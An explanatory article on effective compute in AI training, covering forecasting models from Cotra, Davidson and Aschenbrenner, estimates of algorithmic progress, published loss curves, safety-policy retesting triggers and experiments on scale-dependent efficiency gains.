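# Annual growth in effective compute: physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency

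## What effective compute means and how forecasts use it

Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer uses to train an AI model, multiplied by the efficiency of today's training methods relative to those of some earlier year. Halving the computation needed to reach a given level of performance therefore counts the same as doubling the computation used. Forecasters often estimate that effective compute grows around tenfold a year or more, and they use that growth to predict when AI systems will be able to do particular kinds of work, especially AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have also used effective compute to decide when a model has changed enough to need new safety tests.

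Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), an explainer from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Numbers this large are easier to handle as orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Growth of half an OOM a year means multiplying by about 3.2 each year.

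Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions by showing it good answers and rewarding it for outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

A scaling law is an observed relationship between the size of a training run and how well the resulting model predicts unseen text. In the usual form, the error is L = L₀ + aC^(−b), where C is training compute, L₀ is the error floor, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to a series of smaller runs. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining error above the floor, which is why forecasters count in factors of ten and think they can extrapolate. However, the law only describes prediction error, and the link between lower error and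 usable ability is less exact.

### The definition and its arithmetic

Effective compute is A × C, where C is the physical compute of a training run (the FLOP actually performed) and A is the efficiency gain over the methods of a reference year.

On a graph with capability on the vertical axis and training FLOP on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the methods of the reference year trace a rising curve. Methods three times as efficient reach the same capability with a third of the FLOP, so the whole curve shifts left by 0.48 OOM, the base-10 logarithm of three. The same amount of training compute now yields more capability. The shift measures the compute-equivalent gain of the new methods, which is the factor by which training compute would have had to grow to get the same result with the old ones. A single number can describe the shift only if it is the same everywhere along the curve. If an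 improvement helps large runs more than small ones, the curve changes shape and A depends on the size of the run.

Suppose that the physical compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, and that algorithmic progress cuts the FLOP needed for a given capability to a third each year. Effective compute then grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year, and after two years it is about 180 times its starting level. In orders of magnitude (OOM), the annual growth is 0.65 + 0.48 = 1.13. Physical compute contributes about 58% of this sum and algorithmic progress contributes the rest.

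An effective compute figure must specify a reference year for algorithmic efficiency. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) gives the example that one FLOP spent with 2025 software may be worth ten spent with 2020 software. At that ratio, a 2025 training run of 10²⁶ FLOP equals 10²⁷ FLOP at 2020 methods, but 10²⁶ at 2025 methods. The choice of reference year doesn't affect the annual growth rate, but it matters when a forecaster compares the total with a fixed requirement. Comparing a requirement stated at 2020 methods with compute stated at 2023 methods leaves out three years of algorithmic progress. If efficiency triples each year, the resulting error is a factor of 27, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, which shifts the predicted date by about 1.3 years when effective compute grows 13.5-fold annually.

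### A requirement that falls over time

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was the most influential early forecast of this kind. It estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report measured compute in physical FLOP and lowered the amount required as methods improved, instead of counting those improvements as extra compute. The two approaches are equivalent: if algorithmic efficiency times physical compute (A × C) must reach R, then C must reach R ÷ A.

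She first estimated what such a model would take with the algorithms of 2020, using the human brain as a guide. For the cases to which she gave most weight, the formula was

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α.

F is the computation the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to handle as much data as a person handles in one second. Cotra centred F on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, which she centred on about 3 × 10¹⁴. K·P^α comes from a scaling law and is the number of data points a model of that size needs. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much data the model must process before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped. Feedback is immediate when the task is predicting the next word, but might take years when it is running a research project. Cotra considered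 any value of H from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and the choice of H alone moved her median requirement from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP.

Other anchors widened the range. The one based on the computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 gave about 10²⁸ FLOP, and the one based on the computation in all nervous systems over evolutionary history gave about 10⁴¹. According to Epoch AI, Cotra gave the anchors based on brain-sized neural networks a combined weight of 65% and reserved 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

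Cotra then made assumptions about growth. The compute required with 2020 algorithms would halve every two to three years, down to a floor that differed by anchor: some requirements could fall by two orders of magnitude, the evolutionary one by five. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. After 2025, these rates amount to yearly multiples of about 1.3 from algorithms, 1.3 from falling prices and 1.4 from spending, which together give growth of roughly 2.5 times a year, or 0.4 OOM. Combining this growth with the spread of requirements gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050, and Cotra rounded her median to 2050.

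The algorithmic term had the least support. Cotra based it mainly on work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who had retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the FLOP needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers could optimise more directly for a well-defined image benchmark than for a transformative model that did not yet exist. She wrote that she had spent less time on this component than on any other, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reprints.

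That retrospective traces most of the forecast's error to the same source. It draws on John Crox's comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figures give 10.7-fold. Their assumptions about spending and prices were close, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year instead of 200%. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 above, probably because it includes the faster spending growth that Cotra expected before 2025.) Growing by ten orders of magnitude takes 18 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than ten at 10.7-fold.

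Cotra had begun to revise her forecast well before that. In August 2022 she moved her median from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*), partly because she had lowered her bar for transformative AI. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. She also raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar had bought in 2020 nearly tenfold, and came to expect spending and research to respond to commercial success instead of following a fixed trend. In early 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence) that the software engineering forecasts she had made that January already looked much too conservative.

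Some people disagreed with Cotra's date for reasons other than growth rates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports on a forecasting tournament whose participants gave their own figures for some of her inputs. With inputs from the tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions, her model gives a probability of about 35% for transformative AI by 2070. When the superforecasters were asked for that probability directly, their median answer was 3.75%. Most of that gap must come from disagreement with the model's other premise, that a given quantity of effective compute is enough for a given ability.

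### Growth that depends on investment and automation

Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, kept that premise but replaced the fixed trends. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could perform all of them. He calls the ratio between their training requirements the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, from 10³² to 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, though he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

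Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the size of the gap is weak, and it supports different estimates. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements as large as the one between those models would cross the gap, which implies about five orders of magnitude. The relation between brain size and measured intelligence suggests closer to two. The gap exceeds five if full automation needs training on tasks that last months while partial automation needs only tasks that last seconds. It could also be small if companies find it so awkward to hand over a fifth of a job that AI able to do that fifth profitably would already be close to doing the whole job.

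Speed is the other half of the calculation. Davidson writes effective compute in the largest training run as software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent, so that the three growth rates add. Each then gets its own explanation:

- Spending on AI chips worldwide doubles about every three years. The share that goes to the largest run triples each year until it reaches a ceiling, after which that source of growth is gone.
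- Hardware follows research effort. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has brought about five doublings of FLOP per dollar.
- Software follows research effort too, with about 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative spending. If that spending grows by 25% a year, efficiency doubles every 2.2 years.

The faster investment begins once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, when, in Davidson's phrase, the relevant actors "wake up" to its value.

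Automation feeds back into all three. If AI takes over a fraction x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI systems may also do far more work on their tasks than people did, which could raise the multiplier to as much as 1/(1 − x)³ at the bottleneck strength Davidson thinks most likely. Automating 20% of tasks makes research 1.25 to 2 times as fast, and automating half makes it 2 to 8 times as fast. Diminishing returns later reduce these immediate gains. Machinery for hardware research and computing power for software experiments also remain scarce however many AI systems there are.

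In a simple version without automation, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year and crosses a gap of four orders of magnitude in eight years. The full model takes about twelve years if automation has no effect and about five if it does. When Davidson let all the uncertain quantities vary together, the median fell to three years, partly because the gap is also small in the combinations where general AI is easy to build. The annual growth rate is a result of the model rather than a constant, and it rises as the gap closes.

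Davidson, however, followed Cotra in assuming that software efficiency would double every 2.5 years before any of this feedback. He knew that most measurements in particular fields gave doubling times of one to two years, called his choice conservative, and estimated that a less conservative one would bring general AI forward by two to five years. His assumption was much too cautious. His model put the median arrival at 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model with the same training requirements. Astral Codex Ten reports that Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's growth figures gives 2030.

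### Trend lines and unhobbling

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Situational Awareness (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extends two straight trend lines on a logarithmic graph, without relying on the brain or an economic model. The physical compute in frontier models had grown by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year for a decade and a half. Published studies of image and language models suggest that algorithmic efficiency had grown at about the same rate. He adds the two trends together and estimates the resulting gain in ability from the gain that came with the last increase of similar size.

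That step ran from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. Physical compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000, and Aschenbrenner credits better algorithms with another one to two orders of magnitude, for a total of 4.5 to 6. He roughly compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student. For 2023 to 2027 he predicts a further 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, with a best guess of about 5, or 100,000-fold. If that guess is right and GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading lab in 2027 could train an equally capable model in about a minute.

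Situational Awareness's best guess of 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of growth in effective compute over four years is higher than the trend lines imply. If physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by 0.5 OOMs a year, effective compute grows by 4 OOMs in four years, which is less than the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Reaching 5 requires physical compute to grow by 3 OOMs instead of 2. According to Situational Awareness, that would take a computing cluster costing over $100 billion, which it considers plausible but less certain than a cluster a tenth as large. The earlier jump also included a one-time gain between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when OpenAI went from a small experiment to a whole data centre.

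Neither figure includes what Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling. A model fresh from pretraining may have abilities it cannot use, just as a person would do badly at mathematics if they had to give the first answer that came to mind. Letting the model reason step by step removes this handicap, as do access to software tools, a longer working memory for documents, training on human preferences, and "scaffolding", which uses several model calls to plan a task, propose answers and criticise them. These changes cost little compared with pretraining. Aschenbrenner gives rough equivalents, such as a more than tenfold gain in effective compute from step-by-step reasoning on mathematics, but he concedes that unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale, and the gains vary considerably by task.

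Aschenbrenner hoped for the largest gains from letting models think longer. A GPT-4-era model could make good use of a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) when reasoning, which he likens to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. A 2021 study by Andy Jones had found that, in the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. If language models traded the two at a similar rate, four more orders of magnitude of thinking would be worth about three of pretraining, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner doesn't claim that they do, and a board game is weak evidence that the rate holds more generally.

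In the argument for automated researchers, another jump the size of the last one should take models from the level of a bright high-school student to something like that of an expert with a doctorate. Unhobbling should turn that expert from a chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker" that can work on a project for weeks. Because AI research can be done remotely, he finds it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do the job of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, and he expects them to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

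The growth rates in Aschenbrenner's forecast are firmer than its assumption that equal increases in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, produce equal advances in a model's level of human schooling. He himself calls the comparison with schooling highly imperfect. He also warned that training data could run short. Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, had already trained on over 15 trillion tokens, close to everything usable in a large public copy of the web, and repeating the same text brings rapidly shrinking returns. He thought the labs would probably find a way around the shortage, but saw a real chance that progress would stall.

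### When to test a model again

AI companies have also used effective compute in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Thorough testing takes time, so a developer needs a rule for deciding when a new model differs enough from the last one tested to need testing again. Physical compute alone would be a poor basis for that rule, because a better method can make a model more capable without more physical compute. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI therefore committed to running evaluations at every doubling of effective compute during training.

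Anthropic settled on a longer interval. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* divided testing into a preliminary and a comprehensive assessment. Under the October 2024 revision, according to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company would routinely check whether six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold since the last comprehensive assessment, and if so would carry out a new one. At 13.5-fold annual growth, effective compute quadruples in a little over six months, so the two limits nearly coincide. At the 3.6-fold growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, quadrupling would take 13 months, so the six-month limit would come first. The six-month limit also covers improvements in tools and post-training, which are easy to miss when measuring effective compute.

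Anthropic has since rebuilt the policy. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from February 24, centres on a roadmap for safety work and on Risk Reports, which have their own provisions on scope and timing. Version 3.4, in effect from July 8, has the same structure. Neither version has a section for the preliminary and comprehensive assessments, so at least the procedure that included the fourfold trigger is gone.

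## Estimates from released models and company disclosures

### Physical compute at the frontier

For most of the past decade, growth in physical compute was fairly steady. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that the training compute of notable AI models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. The compute used for the ten largest models at any given time grew faster at first, then slowed to 4.2-fold a year after about 2018. Compute for language models grew 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017, mainly because they started small. Once the largest language models had caught up with the biggest AI systems of other kinds, around 2020, their growth fell to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI summarises these trends as growth of four to five times a year.

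The rule of fourfold annual growth fits past models reasonably well. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Fourfold annual growth from there gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10²⁵ for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that those two models took 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, respectively. Three more years at the same pace would put the largest training run of December 2026 between 3 × 10²⁷ and 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

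On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute needed to train Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP, and some used much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These include models that advanced the frontier of capability. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes post-training. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows for exceptions, which probably include Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable.

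Epoch AI's trend describes the largest runs, so McCandlish's statement doesn't refute it. The statement does show that a model can be among the most capable in the world with perhaps a thirtieth of the compute that the trend implies for the largest runs. Anson Ho of Epoch AI had observed earlier in 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress now dominates the growth in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan adds that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

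### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

The most direct method is to fix a level of capability and track the minimum training compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown used this method in the study Cotra relied on, and found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold by 2019.

The alternative is to fit a scaling law with a time term. Anson Ho and colleagues did so for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. Their equation has the form

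L = L₀ + p/(N*)^α + q/(D*)^β,

where N* = N·e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D* = D·e^(h(Y − Y₀)).

L is the prediction error and L₀ is its floor. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and Y is the year of publication. The constants p, q, α and β describe how error falls as N and D grow, while g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods reduce the parameters and data needed. A model published one year later can reach the same error with N smaller by a factor of e^g and D smaller by a factor of e^h. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(g+h) a year. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold reduction each year.

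Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had earlier applied a similar method to image classifiers. More recent studies replace prediction error with benchmark scores, which are closer to what users care about. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also worked on, puts models that took different tests on a common scale, which allows comparisons over a longer period. Aaron Scher used benchmark scores to estimate "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of performance that some developer has already reached. Scher suggested that it might be as fast as 60-fold a year. Parker Whitfill and colleagues fitted their own statistical model and got a much lower figure.

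Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2025 essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek that his team's work in 2020 had implied a rate of about 1.68-fold a year. He guessed that the rate had since risen to about fourfold.

| Estimate | Data | Method | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 (historical) | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Least compute for a fixed accuracy | About 1.7x (44x in total) |
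| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 (historical) | Image classifiers | Scaling law with a time term | About 2.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (historical) | Language models' prediction error, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a time term | 3x (95% interval 1.5–64x) |
| *Rosetta Stone*, 2025 | Benchmark scores on a common scale | Statistical model | 6x (2–50x across model families) |
| *Rosetta Stone*, 2025 | The same | Direct observation of compute at similar capability | 10x (2–400x) |
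| Scher, 2025 | Benchmark scores | Least compute for a fixed capability | Median 16x; overall guess 20x (80% interval 2–200x) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | Statistical model | 3x (95% interval 2–40x) |
| Amodei, 2025 | None published | Judgement | About 4x |

Except for Amodei's, the 2024 and 2025 figures are as Epoch AI lists them. The interval for Ho and colleagues is wider than the one in their paper because it comes from a later calculation with updated data.

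These estimates all indicate fast progress but differ in most other respects, partly because companies seldom publish training compute, so each fit rests on few models. Estimates made at a fixed capability are especially fragile because they depend on how efficient the first developer to reach that level was. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a monthly rate would imply an annual gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, but it reflects a difference in efficiency between two companies in the summer of 2025.

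Whitfill pointed out a related weakness in statistical models. Ho's 2025 analysis assumed that every lab had equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. If labs with better methods also tend to train larger models, the fit attributes to scale some of the gains that came from methods. If the most efficient labs are instead short of chips, it attributes too little to scale. According to Whitfill, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than Ho's estimate, and Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". McCandlish's statement raises a further problem. If researchers overestimated the compute used for recent Claude models, they underestimated both those models' efficiency and recent progress.

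Post-training is mostly missing from these estimates because there is too little public data on how much compute it uses. Ho and a co-author found that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Anthropic once put post-training progress at threefold a year but called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning. Benchmarks can also overstate progress, since developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

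A few simpler checks also give several-fold growth a year. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies that algorithmic efficiency grew 2- to 5-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models, and attributed about threefold a year to algorithms. However, prices reflect the cost of running a model, which can fall without any change in the cost of training it.

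Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions industry rumours of higher gains, of "10x/year", and guesses that companies calculate them by estimating how many times more compute last year's methods would need to match their newest model. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a 2026 model trained on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP matches what 2025 methods would have achieved with 10²⁶, a gain of about 3.3. Companies can calculate this far more precisely than outsiders because they have their own scaling curves, but the result depends on the size of the training run at which they make the comparison.

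### How much of past progress came from scale

By most accounts, scale contributed more than algorithms to past improvements in language models. Epoch AI credits scale with about two-thirds of the gains in the decade to 2024. Ho and colleagues credited it with between 60% and 95%, depending on which models they compared. Erdil and Besiroglu found that scale and algorithms contributed about equally to improvements in image classifiers.

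Both studies used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes, because the contributions overlap. Suppose that scale alone would remove 40% of a model's error and better algorithms alone would remove 30%. If each removes its share of whatever error remains, the two together remove 58%, not 70%. Scale gets credit for 40 of those 58 points if it is counted first, but only 28 if it is counted second. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, 34 points, which gives scale 59% of the total. Another reasonable method could put the share anywhere from 48% to 69%.

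The split between physical compute and algorithms also depends on the period and the unit. If physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, when algorithms improve threefold a year, and 40% when they improve tenfold. When a method helps only in large training runs, there is no natural way to divide the credit between the two.

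### From one factor to the total

Ho's best guess in 2026, for Epoch AI, is that algorithmic progress is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This includes gains from better data and post-training as well as better algorithms. He says his guess might vary from day to day.

Multiplying the growth in algorithmic efficiency by 4.5-fold growth in physical compute gives 45-fold growth in effective compute a year, with a range from 9 to 225. A gain of five orders of magnitude takes a little over five years at 9-fold growth and about two years at 225-fold, so using only the central figure hides most of the uncertainty about dates.

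The multiplication is also valid only if both factors are based on the same measure of compute. If a lab keeps pretraining at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP but raises post-training from 1 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its total compute grows 1.8-fold. An analyst who counts only pretraining will see no growth and attribute the resulting improvement to better methods. Multiplying that efficiency gain by the growth in total compute would count the extra post-training twice.

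Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, creates a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 3% of the compute, but this was possible only because BERT had already been trained. Leaving out BERT's training compute makes the efficiency gain look more than thirtyfold.

Combining a 2026 guess about algorithms with a compute trend measured up to 2024 is also risky because training compute may have barely grown since then at some leading developers, as McCandlish's and Ho's remarks suggest. If so, 10-fold is a better central figure for those developers than 45-fold.

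### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Pretraining loss reflects both physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, so it can be used without separating the two. Labs had long kept their loss figures secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from the company's codebase.

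The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the right token. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model in November 2026, scored 0.761, or about 47%. An unreleased model reached 0.732.

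Most of that improvement came within a few months. The independent evaluator METR fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. In this fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The size of the change is uncertain, at roughly 4 to 10 times, but some change is easy to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss moved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

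If all the models followed one scaling law, each further reduction in loss would require a larger multiple of compute than the last, so the sevenfold faster fall in loss would mean that effective compute grew by at least seven times as many orders of magnitude a year. Even growth of half an order of magnitude a year before 2026 would have become three and a half, or about 3,000-fold, which is hard to believe as a lasting rate. The faster fall should therefore not be read as a sevenfold speed-up in effective compute.

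A backlog of delayed work is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong discussion, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's line bends at almost exactly that date. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and then used computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. If so, it makes sense to average over the delay. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, log-perplexity fell by 0.143, or about 0.057 a year, which is two to three times the old rate and little more than a third of the new one.

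Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI concedes the held-out sample is small, though Mowshowitz doubts the bend is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the earlier improvement and make the later fall in loss look more abrupt. The change in tokens would not explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026, but a training mix with more code like OpenAI's might, because the test text is OpenAI's code.

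Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on December 4 in reply to Pachocki, offers a partial check. The two companies' numbers are on different scales, so only the change in slope is comparable. In the values that 机器之心 gives, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An internal model had reached 0.225 by November, a decline of 0.043 a year since April. Anthropic's rate of decline therefore roughly doubled, but that calculation depends on an unreleased model. A backlog peculiar to OpenAI would explain the difference, though two companies are too few to establish that as the cause.

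Loss is an incomplete measure of capability because it does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, have the same log-perplexity, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the later reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower AECI score (137 against 149). Conversely, the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no acceleration in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

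### Aschenbrenner's forecast against the record

Aschenbrenner's trend lines implied that effective compute would grow by one order of magnitude a year, with 0.5 from physical compute and 0.5 from algorithms. Physical compute in the largest runs grew faster than that until 2024, by 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. But a Claude model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 would have five times the physical compute of GPT-4, an increase of 0.7 orders of magnitude in nearly four years, compared with the roughly 1.9 that Aschenbrenner's trend implied.

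For such a model to match Aschenbrenner's trend in effective compute, algorithms would have had to supply the other three orders of magnitude, which requires efficiency to grow about 6.5-fold a year. That rate is well within Ho's range and below his best guess. At the bottom of the range, twofold a year, the model would have gained only about 1.8 orders of magnitude in total, half of what the trend implied.

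So effective compute may well have grown as fast as Aschenbrenner forecast, with algorithms contributing far more of the growth than he expected. But this comparison makes his forecast look somewhat better than it was, because Ho's 10-fold figure covers post-training, including the training that taught models to reason at length. Aschenbrenner counted much of that as "unhobbling", which he expected to come on top of the order of magnitude a year.

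## Training experiments and the limits of a single scale

Researchers can use controlled experiments to find which changes make training more efficient. They train two models that differ in one ingredient, such as the architecture or the training data, and measure how much compute each needs to reach the same result. Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of one change, because those models differ in many ways at once. Controlled experiments are expensive, so public ones are usually limited to very small models.

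The experiments matter partly because the higher estimates of algorithmic progress seem odd when compared with the models themselves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, it should have increased about a million times over that period, yet the two designs are not very different.

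### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the gains since 2012. They began with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, largely replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary.

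They then swapped individual components of the Transformer for older ones, a procedure called ablation. Most of the newer components saved little compute. A better way of encoding word order cut compute by a factor of 1.44, a new activation function by 1.17, and changes to the learning rate schedule by less than 1.05. The larger gains came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range (1.87x) and from the Adam optimiser (1.67x).

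These gains also overlap. Multiplying the separately measured gains since the first Transformers gives 3.55x, but reverting all of those components together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an older component might work worse in a modern model than in its original one, as a Model T engine might in a modern car. Testing components one at a time can therefore exaggerate what each contributed.

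Switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a larger gain, which grew with scale. The team trained each architecture at eight sizes. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The team then extended the fitted curves, added published estimates for changes they could not test, and estimated a total gain of 21,400x at about 10²³ FLOP. A revision in November 2026 changed several of the figures.

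| Training compute | Gain over an LSTM, original version | Gain, November 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| About 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.3x | 7.9x |
| About 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 26x | 29x |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (extrapolated) | 6,930x | 3,360x |

The gain grows because the two architectures have different scaling exponents. Suppose that the error above the floor is a₁C^(−b₁) for the LSTM and a₂C^(−b₂) for the Transformer. An LSTM matches a Transformer trained on C FLOP when its own compute, C′, satisfies a₁C′^(−b₁) = a₂C^(−b₂). The compute-equivalent gain is then

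C′/C = (a₁/a₂)^(1/b₁) × C^(b₂/b₁ − 1).

With equal exponents, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If the Transformer's exponent is larger, the gain grows with compute, even without new algorithms.

A second scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. The correction matters little at some scales, but improves efficiency by nearly 10x at 10²³ FLOP. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for another 846x at that scale, and together the two changes make up 91% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

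An efficiency multiplier therefore means little unless the compute level is also given. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates from the original results that a developer who had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025 would have gained 155x in algorithmic efficiency instead of 21,400x. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and nearly all of that smaller gain would still have come from replacing the LSTM.

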